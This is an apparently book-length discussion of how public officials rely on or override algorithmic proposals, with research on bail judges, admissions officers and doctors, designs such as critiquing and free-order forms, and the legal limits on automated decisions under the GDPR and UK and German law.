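People may also follow some proposals more readily because of who the proposals are about. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied this in the Netherlands by showing participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. In their first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

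The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The pattern did not appear in a third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. The experiment took place soon after the scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible but difficult to test. The effect may instead be smaller among officials than among other people.

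All three experiments compared a computer's advice with a person's. Participants may have accepted too much bad advice from both, so the lack of a difference does not show that they resisted it.

Selective use can also stem less from stereotypes than from confidence in one's own judgment. In the experiment in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Dutch police officers using a mock predictive policing system trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their professional intuition. This protects against some of the system's mistakes. But if there are only two options and an officer follows only advice that matches his or her own view, the officer always decides as he or she would have alone, so the system can make the officer more confident but can never correct a mistake. An official who is quick to suspect hidden partners would accept a proposal of "joint household" and reject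 the opposite proposal.

Outside the laboratory, officials' discretion has reduced differences between groups in some places and increased them in others. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites examples of both. In Allegheny County, following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent difference between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated, and the screeners' judgment narrowed it to 9 per cent. In Kentucky, judges overrode the recommended bail decision to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Neither result can be assumed elsewhere, so an authority has to compare overrides between groups in its own records.

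### Judges who did worse than the algorithm

Overriding an algorithm more often does not in itself improve decisions, as evidence from American bail courts shows. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges, who decide whether defendants may go home before trial, and 37,855 cases in a large city on the East Coast. An algorithm estimated each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

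To find out whether the overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same rate of release. A strict judge who releases only the safest defendants will see little misconduct, but this does not mean that the judge is good at predicting it. The measure for each judge was

difference = misconduct among those the judge released − misconduct among those the algorithm would have released.

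Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 144 of them (18 per cent) miss court or are arrested again. If the algorithm had released the 800 defendants with the lowest scores, and 125 of them had missed court or been arrested again, its rate would have been about 15.6 per cent, or about 2.4 percentage points lower than the judge's.

The second rate is hard to establish because nobody can observe how a detained person would have behaved after release. The researchers relied on the fact that cases reach the judges almost at random. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate among the defendants they release is close to the rate for the whole group. The researchers extrapolated from the relationship between release and misconduct to estimate the rate if a judge released everyone in the group.

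They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all judges would have done better by tossing a coin. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar years of experience. Their success seems to come from how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with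 no detectable improvement in their results.

But courts differ from agencies, and bail is an unusual decision even for a court. The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the researchers could count their mistakes. The judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. An official who decides whether two people share a household does not have to predict anything and can ask them for bank statements. If the official spares the woman the 20 per cent cut because her child was ill, no later event will show whether that was right.

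Some overrides that look like mistakes may also reflect a different view of what matters. Lee and colleagues describe a study of Virginia's introduction of risk scores for sentencing, which found that judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. A defendant's youth may make another offence more likely and still be a reason for mercy. Such an override is under-reliance only if the judge's sole task was to predict reoffending.

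### A score and a recommendation

In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, experienced admissions officers at a selective American university read 19,545 applications while making real admissions decisions. Each application came with a score from 1 to 10 for how likely the applicant was to be admitted. The researchers had built two models of similar accuracy, which gave different scores to 73 per cent of the applicants, and they chose at random which score an officer saw. Because both models were defensible, the researchers could test the effect of a higher score without giving anyone a score from a model they knew to be worse.

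When the models disagreed, officers admitted about 4.4 per cent of applicants when shown the higher score and 4.0 per cent when shown the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant, and it did not grow steadily with the size of the disagreement. The data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But so few applicants were admitted that one point would still have raised an applicant's chances by about a quarter, so a moderate effect remains possible.

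The experiment does not measure over-reliance, because admission decisions have no correct answer. It also cannot distinguish officers who ignored the score from officers who used it but allowed for small differences. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications needed attention, with no recommendation to admit or reject.

An explicit recommendation may have more influence. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the judges' decisions changed even though the algorithm's predictions stayed the same.

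The judges had therefore learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright considers the results consistent with the idea that judges carry less of the blame for a mistake if they followed a recommendation. An official may likewise find it convenient to have a proposal to point to if a decision turns out badly.

Public attention can also lead officials to follow an algorithm more often without using it more effectively. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

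### Why the results differ

Whether officials' changes help depends largely on whether they know something the model does not. The Zurich students had only the model's data and their changes did harm, while the Allegheny screeners, who had a telephone call and the original records, corrected some of the errors. Lee and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University. Schechtman and others estimated in 2025 that advisers in that trial had plausibly used information outside the algorithm to target about two-thirds of their interventions.

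Extra information helps only if it is relevant, as the bail judges show. In the assistance claim, the official who has talked to the woman knows about the sick child and has good grounds to reject a proposed cut. If an official knows only that she seemed evasive on the telephone, that extra information could make the decision worse.

Experience is a less reliable guide to how well officials respond to proposals than one might expect, partly because researchers mean different things by it. In the immigration experiment, it meant having once been an applicant, which probably helped participants understand the rules. For the bail judges, it meant years on the bench, which did not distinguish the better judges from the worse. The Allegheny screeners had practice in making the same decision from the same records without a score.

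Feedback might turn experience into skill, but it is often one-sided. A bail judge finds out when a released defendant is arrested again, but never finds out that a detained defendant would have behaved well. Similarly, the woman may appeal if the benefits office wrongly finds that she shares a household, but she is unlikely to appeal if it wrongly pays her the full rate. An official who learns only from appeals could become too generous without realising it.

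Seeing a model's mistakes but not its successes can also lead to under-reliance. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to discount a model's forecasts after seeing it fail, even if the alternative is a person who fails more often. One memorable wrong proposal can influence an official more than hundreds of right ones that nobody had reason to discuss.

Errors also differ in how easy they are to see. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, where someone acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. If the program adds another person's wages to the woman's income, the official can compare the figure with her payslips, but if it leaves out her reason for missing the appointment, the official has nothing to check. An explanation of the output does not necessarily help. In *‘Just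 like I thought’*, explanations had no effect on the police officers' trust.

How officials respond also depends on whether they can establish the truth at the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that much of the research on over-reliance concerns diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, while research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts, where everyone is sometimes wrong. The woman's earnings and the other adult's payments towards the rent are matters of fact, so an official can check a proposal about them in a way that a judge cannot check a forecast. Deciding whether those payments amount to a joint household still takes legal judgment.

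Finally, checking takes time, and an official may quite reasonably skip it. From the office's point of view, a check saves time if

chance that the proposal is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × time saved by finding it > time the check takes.

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and finds three-quarters of all errors, and each error found saves the office 120 minutes of work on an appeal. In the invented office, the model is wrong on 3 per cent of routine claims, so checking one saves an average of 0.03 × 0.75 × 120 = 2.7 minutes, which is less than the check takes. The model is wrong on 40 per cent of claims that need judgment, so checking one of those saves an average of 36 minutes.

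An official who cannot tell the two types of claim apart knows only that the model is wrong on 10.4 per cent of all claims. A check saves about 9.4 minutes on average, slightly less than it takes, so an official who wants to save time will check nothing. All 104 wrong proposals would go through, although 80 of them are in claims that were well worth checking. The calculation also leaves out the claimant's loss. A wrong finding about her household costs the woman 286 a month, and if she never appeals, the office's own figures would show no loss.

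## Letting the official control the consultation

An official who accepts every proposal to save time may be using a screen that offers little more than a finished answer and a button to accept it. *Beyond Intelligent Interfaces* (1992) describes classical expert systems similarly, as programs that asked the user many questions and then returned an answer. It proposes cooperative systems instead, in which the user and the program share the problem-solving, in roles that depend on the task and the user's knowledge.

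To divide the work this way, designers have to decide who controls each part of the consultation. The table lists seven points where the official can have control.

| Point of control | In the woman's assistance claim |
|---|---|
| When to consult | The official runs the program before talking to her, afterwards, or only for the calculation |
| Which question comes next | The official starts with the missed appointment because she has just brought it up |
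| What information to volunteer | The official enters the child's illness although no question covers it |
| How to read an open-textured term | The official decides that an occasional payment towards the rent is not a "contribution" |
| Which weights or assumptions to change | The official assumes that the other adult moves out next month and looks at the new rate |
| Which explanation to see | The official asks why the rate fell and skips the explanation of the earnings |
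| Which part of a proposal to reject | The official accepts the income figure and rejects the cut |

An authority can formally grant this control and still make it hard to use. Sweden's public employment service has a statistical model that recommends whether a jobseeker should join a support programme. According to *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, caseworkers see the recommendation and a ranked list of ten factors, but they have reported that they cannot tell which factors were decisive. The list can even include a factor that counted against the recommendation. For example, the agency may judge a 50-year-old who lost his job two weeks ago "too near" to the job market, refuse him a place, and give his age as a reason, even though his age lowered his estimated chance of finding work. To overrule a refusal, caseworkers have to contact a special working group that rarely makes exceptions,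 and some are reluctant to try.

### A system-led interview

In a system-led interview, the program asks the questions and the official answers them. About 80 Dutch municipalities process assistance claims this way with the PKO knowledge systems, which were still in use in May 2026 according to the Algorithm Register's *Social Domain* entry for Dantumadiel. The Algorithm Register has a fuller description from Doesburg, which has used the systems since 2019:

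1. The program retrieves what the municipality and the population register already hold about the claimant.
2. It asks set questions, and the answers determine the path through a decision tree.
3. It suggests choices along the way, and the official can depart from them at any stage.
4. It saves the answers in the municipality's case records.
5. It generates a decision and a report, and the official can override the outcome.

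In an invented interview for the woman's claim, the first screen shows her name, date of birth and address, and the official confirms them. The second shows her wages and the resulting deduction. The third shows that another adult lives at her address, with a question about whether that person contributes to the costs. The official knows about the rent and clicks "yes". The fourth screen has "Joint household: yes" already selected, with "no" beside it, and the rate falls from 1,000 to 714. The fifth has a question about whether she attended her appointment. The official clicks "no", and the program displays a proposed 20 per cent cut, which would leave about 571 before it deducts her earnings. The last screen contains a letter ready to print.

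The official could have chosen "no" on the fourth screen. If the program recalculates from there, the rate goes back to 1,000 and the letter changes too, which is much less work than overriding the outcome at the end and redoing the sums by hand. But being able to reject a suggested choice helps only if the official already has a reason to doubt it, and none of the screens included a question about how much the other adult pays or why the woman missed her appointment.

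An interview is still a good choice for claims that depend on fixed rules. A new official can complete one without knowing the order in which the provisions apply, and every claimant gets the same questions. The municipalities also value it because it saves manual work and preserves knowledge. Its main drawback is the fixed order, since people seldom explain their circumstances in the order of a decision tree.

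### A free-order form

A Belgian notary, Luc Van Pelt, wanted a program to support him in client interviews without interrupting the conversation. Belgian notaries certify property sales, and the buyer pays a registration duty whose rate depends on factors such as the type of home. *Legislation in the knowledge base paradigm* (Deryck, Devriendt and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype for his office that lets the notary fill in any item at any time.

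After each entry, the program works out every way of completing the form that fits both the law and the entries so far, and fills in whatever is the same in all of them. In a simplified example, the duty is 1 per cent for social housing, 7 per cent for a modest home and 10 per cent for anything else. If the notary rules out "anything else", the program removes the 10 per cent rate and leaves the other two open.

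The program then marks the questions that can still affect the result. The seller's licence, for instance, matters only for the social housing rate. Once the notary enters a different purpose for the property, the buttons for the licence question turn grey, though the notary can still use them. The developers added this feature because the first version encouraged notaries to ask irrelevant questions.

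The form also distinguishes the values the notary entered from those the program derived. When the notary clicks on a derived value, the form shows a set of the notary's entries that is just sufficient to produce it. The notary can then see why the program derived that value and can revise those entries if the value looks wrong.

A benefits official could use such a form to record the missed appointment and the sick child first, if the woman starts with those. Suppose the office had a fixed rule, like the Dutch pension agency's, that two people who live together and have a child together always share a household. Entering the child would then settle whether the woman shares a household, and the form would grey out the questions about rent and meals.

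The same feature can mislead an official, because the program identifies irrelevant questions using only the rules that the developers have entered. If those rules left out the claimant's circumstances, the program would treat the cut as settled as soon as the official entered the missed appointment. A free-order form is also harder for a new official, who may not know where to begin.

Upkeep seems manageable. The developers needed about ten working days to enter 11 articles of law, but only half a day to update them after a major reform in 2018. That is encouraging for benefit offices, whose rules change often. The evidence on use is much weaker, since the evaluation came from one notary's office and did not measure whether the form prevented mistakes.

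### A what-if model

In a what-if model, the official changes an assumption to see whether the result changes. An early example is DEBORAH, a spreadsheet program from Budapest for legal disputes between two sides. Danyi demonstrates it in *Combination of Case-Based Reasoning and Multi-Attribute Utility Theory* with a dispute between separated parents over custody of their child.

1. The user rates each parent from 0 to 10 on eight attributes, such as the parent's conduct towards the child, and gives each attribute a weight.
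2. The program checks whether one parent is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. If so, it proposes that parent.
3. Otherwise, it calculates how strongly the case favours one parent (its "deviation") and how far its ratings are from those of earlier cases (the "distance").
4. If earlier cases with similar deviations had mixed outcomes, the program proposes the outcome of the most similar one.
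5. The user changes a rating, a weight or another setting, and the program calculates again.

It measures similarity as

similarity = 1 ÷ [(difference in deviation)² + *m* × distance²],

where *m* determines how much the distance counts.

In one earlier case in Danyi's example, the parent who already had custody kept it. That case differed from the current one by 0.24 in deviation and had a distance of 0.33, so with *m* = 1 its similarity is 1 ÷ (0.24² + 0.33²), or about 6.0. Another case, which ended in joint custody, differed by 0.18 and had a distance of 0.66, so its similarity is about 2.1. The program therefore proposed leaving the child with the same parent.

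The user can now look for the value of *m* at which the proposal changes. The two similarities are equal when *m* is about 0.08, so the program would propose joint custody only if the user reduced *m* to less than a tenth of its original value. The proposal therefore hardly depends on *m*. It may depend much more on how the user rated a parent's conduct, which the user can test in the same way.

An official could similarly raise the weight of the child's illness until the program no longer proposes a cut. If a small change is enough, the case is close and deserves more thought. But the weight at which the result changes does not show whether the right weight is higher or lower. Benefit law seldom specifies such weights, so an official with a strong opinion could adjust them until the program produces the result they want. Storing every setting the official tried would make this easier to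 detect.

DEBORAH could compare only two alternatives. It also relied on the assumption that cases with the same ratings must have the same outcome, although Danyi acknowledged that judges' views and the meaning of legal terms change. He regarded the program's output as advice to the judge and thought the program could be useful to law students.

Officials can also ask what-if questions without using weights. In the prototype in *Visible Reasoning* (2026), the user can exclude one of the sources behind an AI recommendation and run the system again. A benefits official could leave out a neighbour's old complaint and see whether the system still proposes treating the claimant as part of a joint household. Fifty software professionals and students tried the prototype and rated whether the ranked evidence helped them "understand and trust" the recommendation. The ratings cannot establish whether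 people made better decisions, and more trust is harmful if the recommendation is wrong.

### Critiquing

A critiquing system comments on a solution that the user has already at least partly worked out. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, considers these systems suitable where it is impractical to program all the necessary knowledge or where users do not want to give up the decision. The question of the household meets the first condition, and the cut arguably meets both.

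With critiquing, the official would first see a screen showing the woman's file, her calculated income, and two empty fields, one for the household and one for the cut. The official would enter "no joint household" and explain that the other adult pays about 100 towards the rent in some months and eats with her once a week, then enter a 20 per cent cut for the missed appointment.

When the official clicks "check", three comments appear beside the entries. The first confirms that the rate of 1,000 follows from the finding on the household. The second has links to two earlier decisions in which regular payments counted as a contribution, and a question about how regular these payments are. The third notes that the reasons for the cut mention no circumstances, and links to the sentence in the woman's letter about her sick child. The official adds that the other adult has paid in only three of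 the past eight months, keeps the finding, and withdraws the cut. The last screen shows the revised decision with a draft of the reasons for the official to correct.

This form still requires the official to make the first assessment, and an official who knows too little about the law may be unable to do so. An official who has already written down a view may also defend it against a good objection. If the program reports only faults, the official may assume that a point is sound when the program never checked it. The screen should therefore list what the program has checked and what it has not.

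An early experiment supports critiquing. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) had medical technologists identify antibodies in four cases, either with a critiquing program or without any decision support. The group with the program made significantly fewer misdiagnoses. There was also a trend towards better results in a case that the program's knowledge did not fully cover. The researchers' explanation is that people who do the task themselves have a basis for judging the computer's reasoning. This is plausible, but the trend concerns a single case. And because the other group had no help, the experiment does not establish that critiquing is better than an interview or a finished proposal.

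### Deciding before seeing the proposal

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether people rely less on a wrong suggestion if they have to think first. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

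The table shows what happened when the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Designs that encouraged thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the extra step helped, but participants still did much worse than people without AI. Across all questions, the step made almost no difference: 57 per cent of choices were correct with it and 56 per cent without it. Participants probably also followed fewer of the AI's correct suggestions when they had the extra step. The three ways of slowing people down did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a short wait.

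Participants rated the slower designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), though they did not like them significantly less. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work found the best replacement more often with the slower designs (11 per cent compared with 2), but the improvement for other participants was small and not statistically significant (6 per cent compared with 3). An office should not expect every official to use the extra step equally well.

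A trial with 70 doctors found no overall advantage in deciding before seeing the AI's analysis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave the doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4, an older language model. The model analysed each case, compared its analysis with the doctor's and commented on both. Doctors who saw its analysis first scored 85 per cent and those who answered first scored 82 per cent, but the difference was not significant. Doctors with conventional resources scored 75 per cent. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who answered first.

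The two experiments probably had different results because the quality of the advice differed. The simulated AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, whereas GPT-4 by itself scored slightly higher than either group of doctors, so following its advice was less risky. Even so, the advice could do harm. Among the doctors who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

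The trial also revealed a problem for critiquing, because the model was apparently influenced by the answer it was meant to check. When the doctor answered first, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list in 48 per cent of a sample of cases, compared with 3 per cent when the model went first. An office can prevent this by having the model complete its assessment before it receives the official's, and hiding the result until the official has decided.

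### Showing evidence without a recommendation

A program can also help without proposing an outcome. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts the usual "recommend and defend" approach with evaluative AI, in which the user chooses which options to examine and the program gives evidence for and against each. For the household, the program might list the shared meals and the rent payments on one side and the separate bank accounts on the other.

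The choice between the two can affect which mistakes people make, even if the number of mistakes stays the same. Suppose two officials each assess 200 claims, 100 of which involve a joint household. The first official identifies 70 of these and wrongly classes 10 other claims as joint. The second identifies 90 and wrongly classes 30 others as joint. Both decide 160 claims correctly, but the second wrongly reduces the benefit of three times as many claimants.

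Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell cases apart from the amount of evidence a person requires. If *H* is the share of joint households an official finds, *F* is the share of other claims wrongly identified as joint households, and *Z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

ability *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

threshold *c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

Both officials have an ability of about 1.8, but the threshold is 0.38 for the first and −0.38 for the second, who accepts weaker evidence.

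Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures in an experiment with 290 people, who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Accuracy was about the same with and without AI. But the threshold was 0.19 lower for people who saw a recommendation than for people who had no AI, and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. For those who saw only evidence, it was 0.09 lower, which was not a significant difference. The gap between evidence alone and a recommendation alone is small and may not be real. The result for explanations is more worrying, because authorities often add them as a safeguard.

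*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) similarly reports that when the model was wrong, showing raters its evidence, reasoning and judgments together roughly halved their odds of choosing the right label. With that reduction, someone who would be right 70 per cent of the time alone would be right about 52 per cent of the time. Versions without the model's judgments did no significant harm, and neither did showing its overall judgment alone. The harm seems to come mainly from combining a judgment with something that makes it more convincing.

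Another option is to show more than one answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people who saw the model's two most likely answers improved their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not significant. The researchers interpret this imbalance as over-reliance, though people did no worse on the questions the model got wrong than they had alone.

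In the same experiment, some people answered parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. This removed the imbalance, but on questions the model got right, they scored 25.1 points lower than people who saw two answers, and therefore about 8 points lower than people working alone. A design can reduce over-reliance by being less helpful, so before choosing one, an office should look at results both on questions the model gets right and on those it gets wrong.

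### Explanations that officials can check

An explanation is more useful if the official can check it against the file. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built for a Los Angeles court that handles debt cases in which the debtor has not responded. The assistant assesses seven legal requirements separately and highlights the passages in the original documents that support each recommendation. A reviewer can therefore reject its finding on the payment date, for example, and keep the other six recommendations.

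In a test with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster than those who did not. The gains were largest for requirements that involved a lot of searching, which suggests that the assistant could help with tasks such as finding a payment in a claimant's bank statements. Because the other students had no assistance, the test cannot show how much the highlighted passages contributed. Highlighting is also of little use when the assistant has overlooked something.

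In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, explanations brought modest improvements, but participants took longer on tasks with AI help. People without tutoring experience followed more of the wrong suggestions, and experienced tutors sometimes rejected correct ones. It may therefore be better to let officials open the explanation they need than to show everyone the same one, though the study did not test this.

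### The costs of giving officials control

Benk and Miller's participants spent 48.5 seconds per puzzle when they saw evidence without a recommendation, compared with 28.9 seconds when they saw only a recommendation. In the doctors' trial, answering first took 688 seconds per case and seeing the AI first took 631, but the difference was not significant. The extra time may be much longer in administrative work. If a first assessment adds 10 minutes per claim, the invented office would need about 167 more hours to do one for all 1,000 claims, but only about 33 to do one for the 200 that need judgment. This is a strong reason to reserve critiquing for those 200 claims, as long as the office can identify them.

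Doctors did not mind deciding first. In both groups, at least 95 per cent enjoyed working with the tool and would use it in their daily work. But each doctor had only an hour with it, and opinions may change when such checks become routine. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students for three months. The tutors found the work repetitive. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made it more stimulating, but they remained unsure whether their corrections had any effect. An office that asks officials to correct a program should tell them what happened to their corrections.

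Letting officials choose when to consult may also affect how other people see them. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) found that lay people rated medical experts' expertise higher when an AI checked the work automatically than when the experts worked alone or decided whether to consult it. These impressions do not show which arrangement leads to better decisions. But an automatic check can still leave the official in control if it begins only after the official has entered a decision.

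An office can combine these forms within one claim. A short interview would be enough for the woman's income, because fixed rules determine which questions matter. A free-order form would suit the conversation about her household and the missed appointment, since she may explain them in any order. The official could then make a provisional decision on both. The program could check that decision and point to the sentence about the sick child.

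## Keeping the output a proposal

Every consultation ends with an official approving a letter. Even if the letter repeats the program's output word for word, the decision may be the official's own, or it may be the program's with the official's signature under it. An output remains a proposal if a competent official adopts it, could have decided otherwise, and answers for the reasons.

A competent official has the legal power to make this type of decision, and the knowledge and documents to make it properly. A trainee may understand the woman's household better than anyone else in the office but lack the power to decide on it. An official with that power may still lack the freedom to decide otherwise, for example if the program cannot save "no joint household" once the address register shows a second adult.

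Reasons are the easiest part of a decision to fake. Suppose the program prints "We have considered your circumstances" in every letter that imposes a 20 per cent cut. If the official never read that the recipient has a sick child, the sentence is false, and the official could not tell a court what the circumstances were.

Pilving and Mikiver, an Estonian Supreme Court judge and a justice ministry adviser, insist that reasons must be genuine. They expect an official to examine the arguments of the person affected, check whether the facts are complete and evaluate the choices before approving a moderately complex decision. A machine may draft the routine parts. The person is entitled to the legal grounds for the decision, and a technical account of the program cannot replace them. In Houston, where the schools used an algorithm to end teachers' contracts, an administrator could not explain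 in court how it worked and claimed to have no control over it.

Pilving and Mikiver also propose an "administrative Turing test", under which people should not be able to tell whether an authority used artificial intelligence to reach a decision. The test was harder to pass when they wrote, around 2020. A language model can now pass it with reasons that no official has considered, so a well-written letter is no longer good evidence of a genuine decision.

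### Who chooses the weights

Genuine reasons matter most when the law leaves a choice. Pilving and Mikiver illustrate this with a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy and a fish factory infected with a dangerous bacterium. The food authority has to weigh consumers' health (*h*) against the factory's freedom to do business (*b*):

relative weight of health = (*I*ₕ × *W*ₕ × *R*ₕ) ÷ (*I*ᵦ × *W*ᵦ × *R*ᵦ).

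For each principle, *I* is the severity of the possible damage, *W* is the principle's general importance and *R* is the probability of the damage. Health must have a relative weight above 1 to justify closing the factory.

As an invented example, suppose the severity is 4 for both health and business, and the importance is 4 for health and 2 for business. The probability of contaminated fish is 0.6, and bankruptcy after a closure is certain. The result is (4 × 4 × 0.6) ÷ (4 × 2 × 1) = 1.2, so the factory closes. If the importance of business is 3 instead, the result is 0.8 and the factory stays open.

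A statistical model can help estimate the 0.6, but whether business counts for 2 or 3 is a value judgment. The official has to be able to defend that judgment, and cannot do so if the program shows only the final 1.2. In Pilving and Mikiver's view, an authority that leaves a complex discretionary decision entirely to an algorithm has failed to exercise its discretion, which is a serious legal error in itself.

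### When a score already counts as the decision

The best-known legal test is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A benefit cut has legal effects, so disputes over benefit cuts are usually about the word "solely".

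An official's signature alone does not exempt a decision from the rule. *Simplification of Administrative Procedures through Fully Automated Decision-Making* (Weitzenboeck, 2021) quotes guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities that require the reviewer to have the "authority and competence to change the decision". The legal scholars Mendoza and Bygrave add that a decision in a person's name is still solely automated if that person did not actively assess the result before it became final. The guidelines are not binding, but the authorities that wrote them also enforce the GDPR.

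The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score but not the factors behind it or their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

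The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) applied the three conditions of Article 22 to the score itself:

1. There must be a decision. The Court considered this concept broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA produced the score automatically by profiling, which means evaluating personal characteristics from data.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

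The Court concluded that calculating a score is itself a decision if the score "plays a determining role" in whether the person gets credit. Treating the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision would have left a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain its calculation and the bank lacked the information to explain it.

Suppose a national agency sends municipalities a score for how likely each claimant is to have an undeclared partner, and the municipalities reduce the benefit in nearly every case with a high score. The agency's scoring could then count as the decision, even though a municipal official signs each letter. How far the Court's reasoning applies is less certain when one office both runs the model and decides, because the Court relied partly on the risk of a gap between separate organisations. Such an office still has to show that its officials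 assess the results.

The judgment sets no percentage above which reliance becomes too strong. A high rate of agreement with the score reveals little by itself, so the office would do better to examine what happens to a claimant when the score conflicts with the rest of the file.

The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects, so an authority cannot make unlawful automated decisions and wait for complaints. Scholars had disagreed about whether the article worked this way, as Weitzenboeck describes.

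The prohibition has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. Weitzenboeck considers the first two unsuitable for public authorities, partly because people who depend on an authority cannot easily refuse consent. That leaves authorisation by law, and the law must protect the people affected. According to the CJEU, it must include measures against errors and discrimination, and give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their views and challenge the decision.

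Article 22 still has its original wording, although the European Commission has proposed changing it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text in which the member states' governments appeared to drop the change. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Freshfields, a law firm, expects a final agreement in the first half of 2027.

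### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with new rules, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful", but a minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

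LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's local-government technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, says human review should be timely, competent and meaningful rather than token.

Under the Act, a decision by the intelligence services is entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A screen with "accept" and "reject" buttons would probably provide that opportunity, even if the official always clicked "accept". The Act's test for other public bodies concerns human involvement, so the buttons alone should not be enough.

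The consequences of failing the test have also changed, because the UK now generally allows solely automated decisions if the person is given information about them and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health information. An office that wrongly describes a quick click as meaningful involvement may therefore deprive the claimant of both these safeguards and a real assessment by an official.

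### German limits on fully automated decisions

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". A margin of assessment is the leeway courts leave an authority in applying certain loosely defined legal terms.

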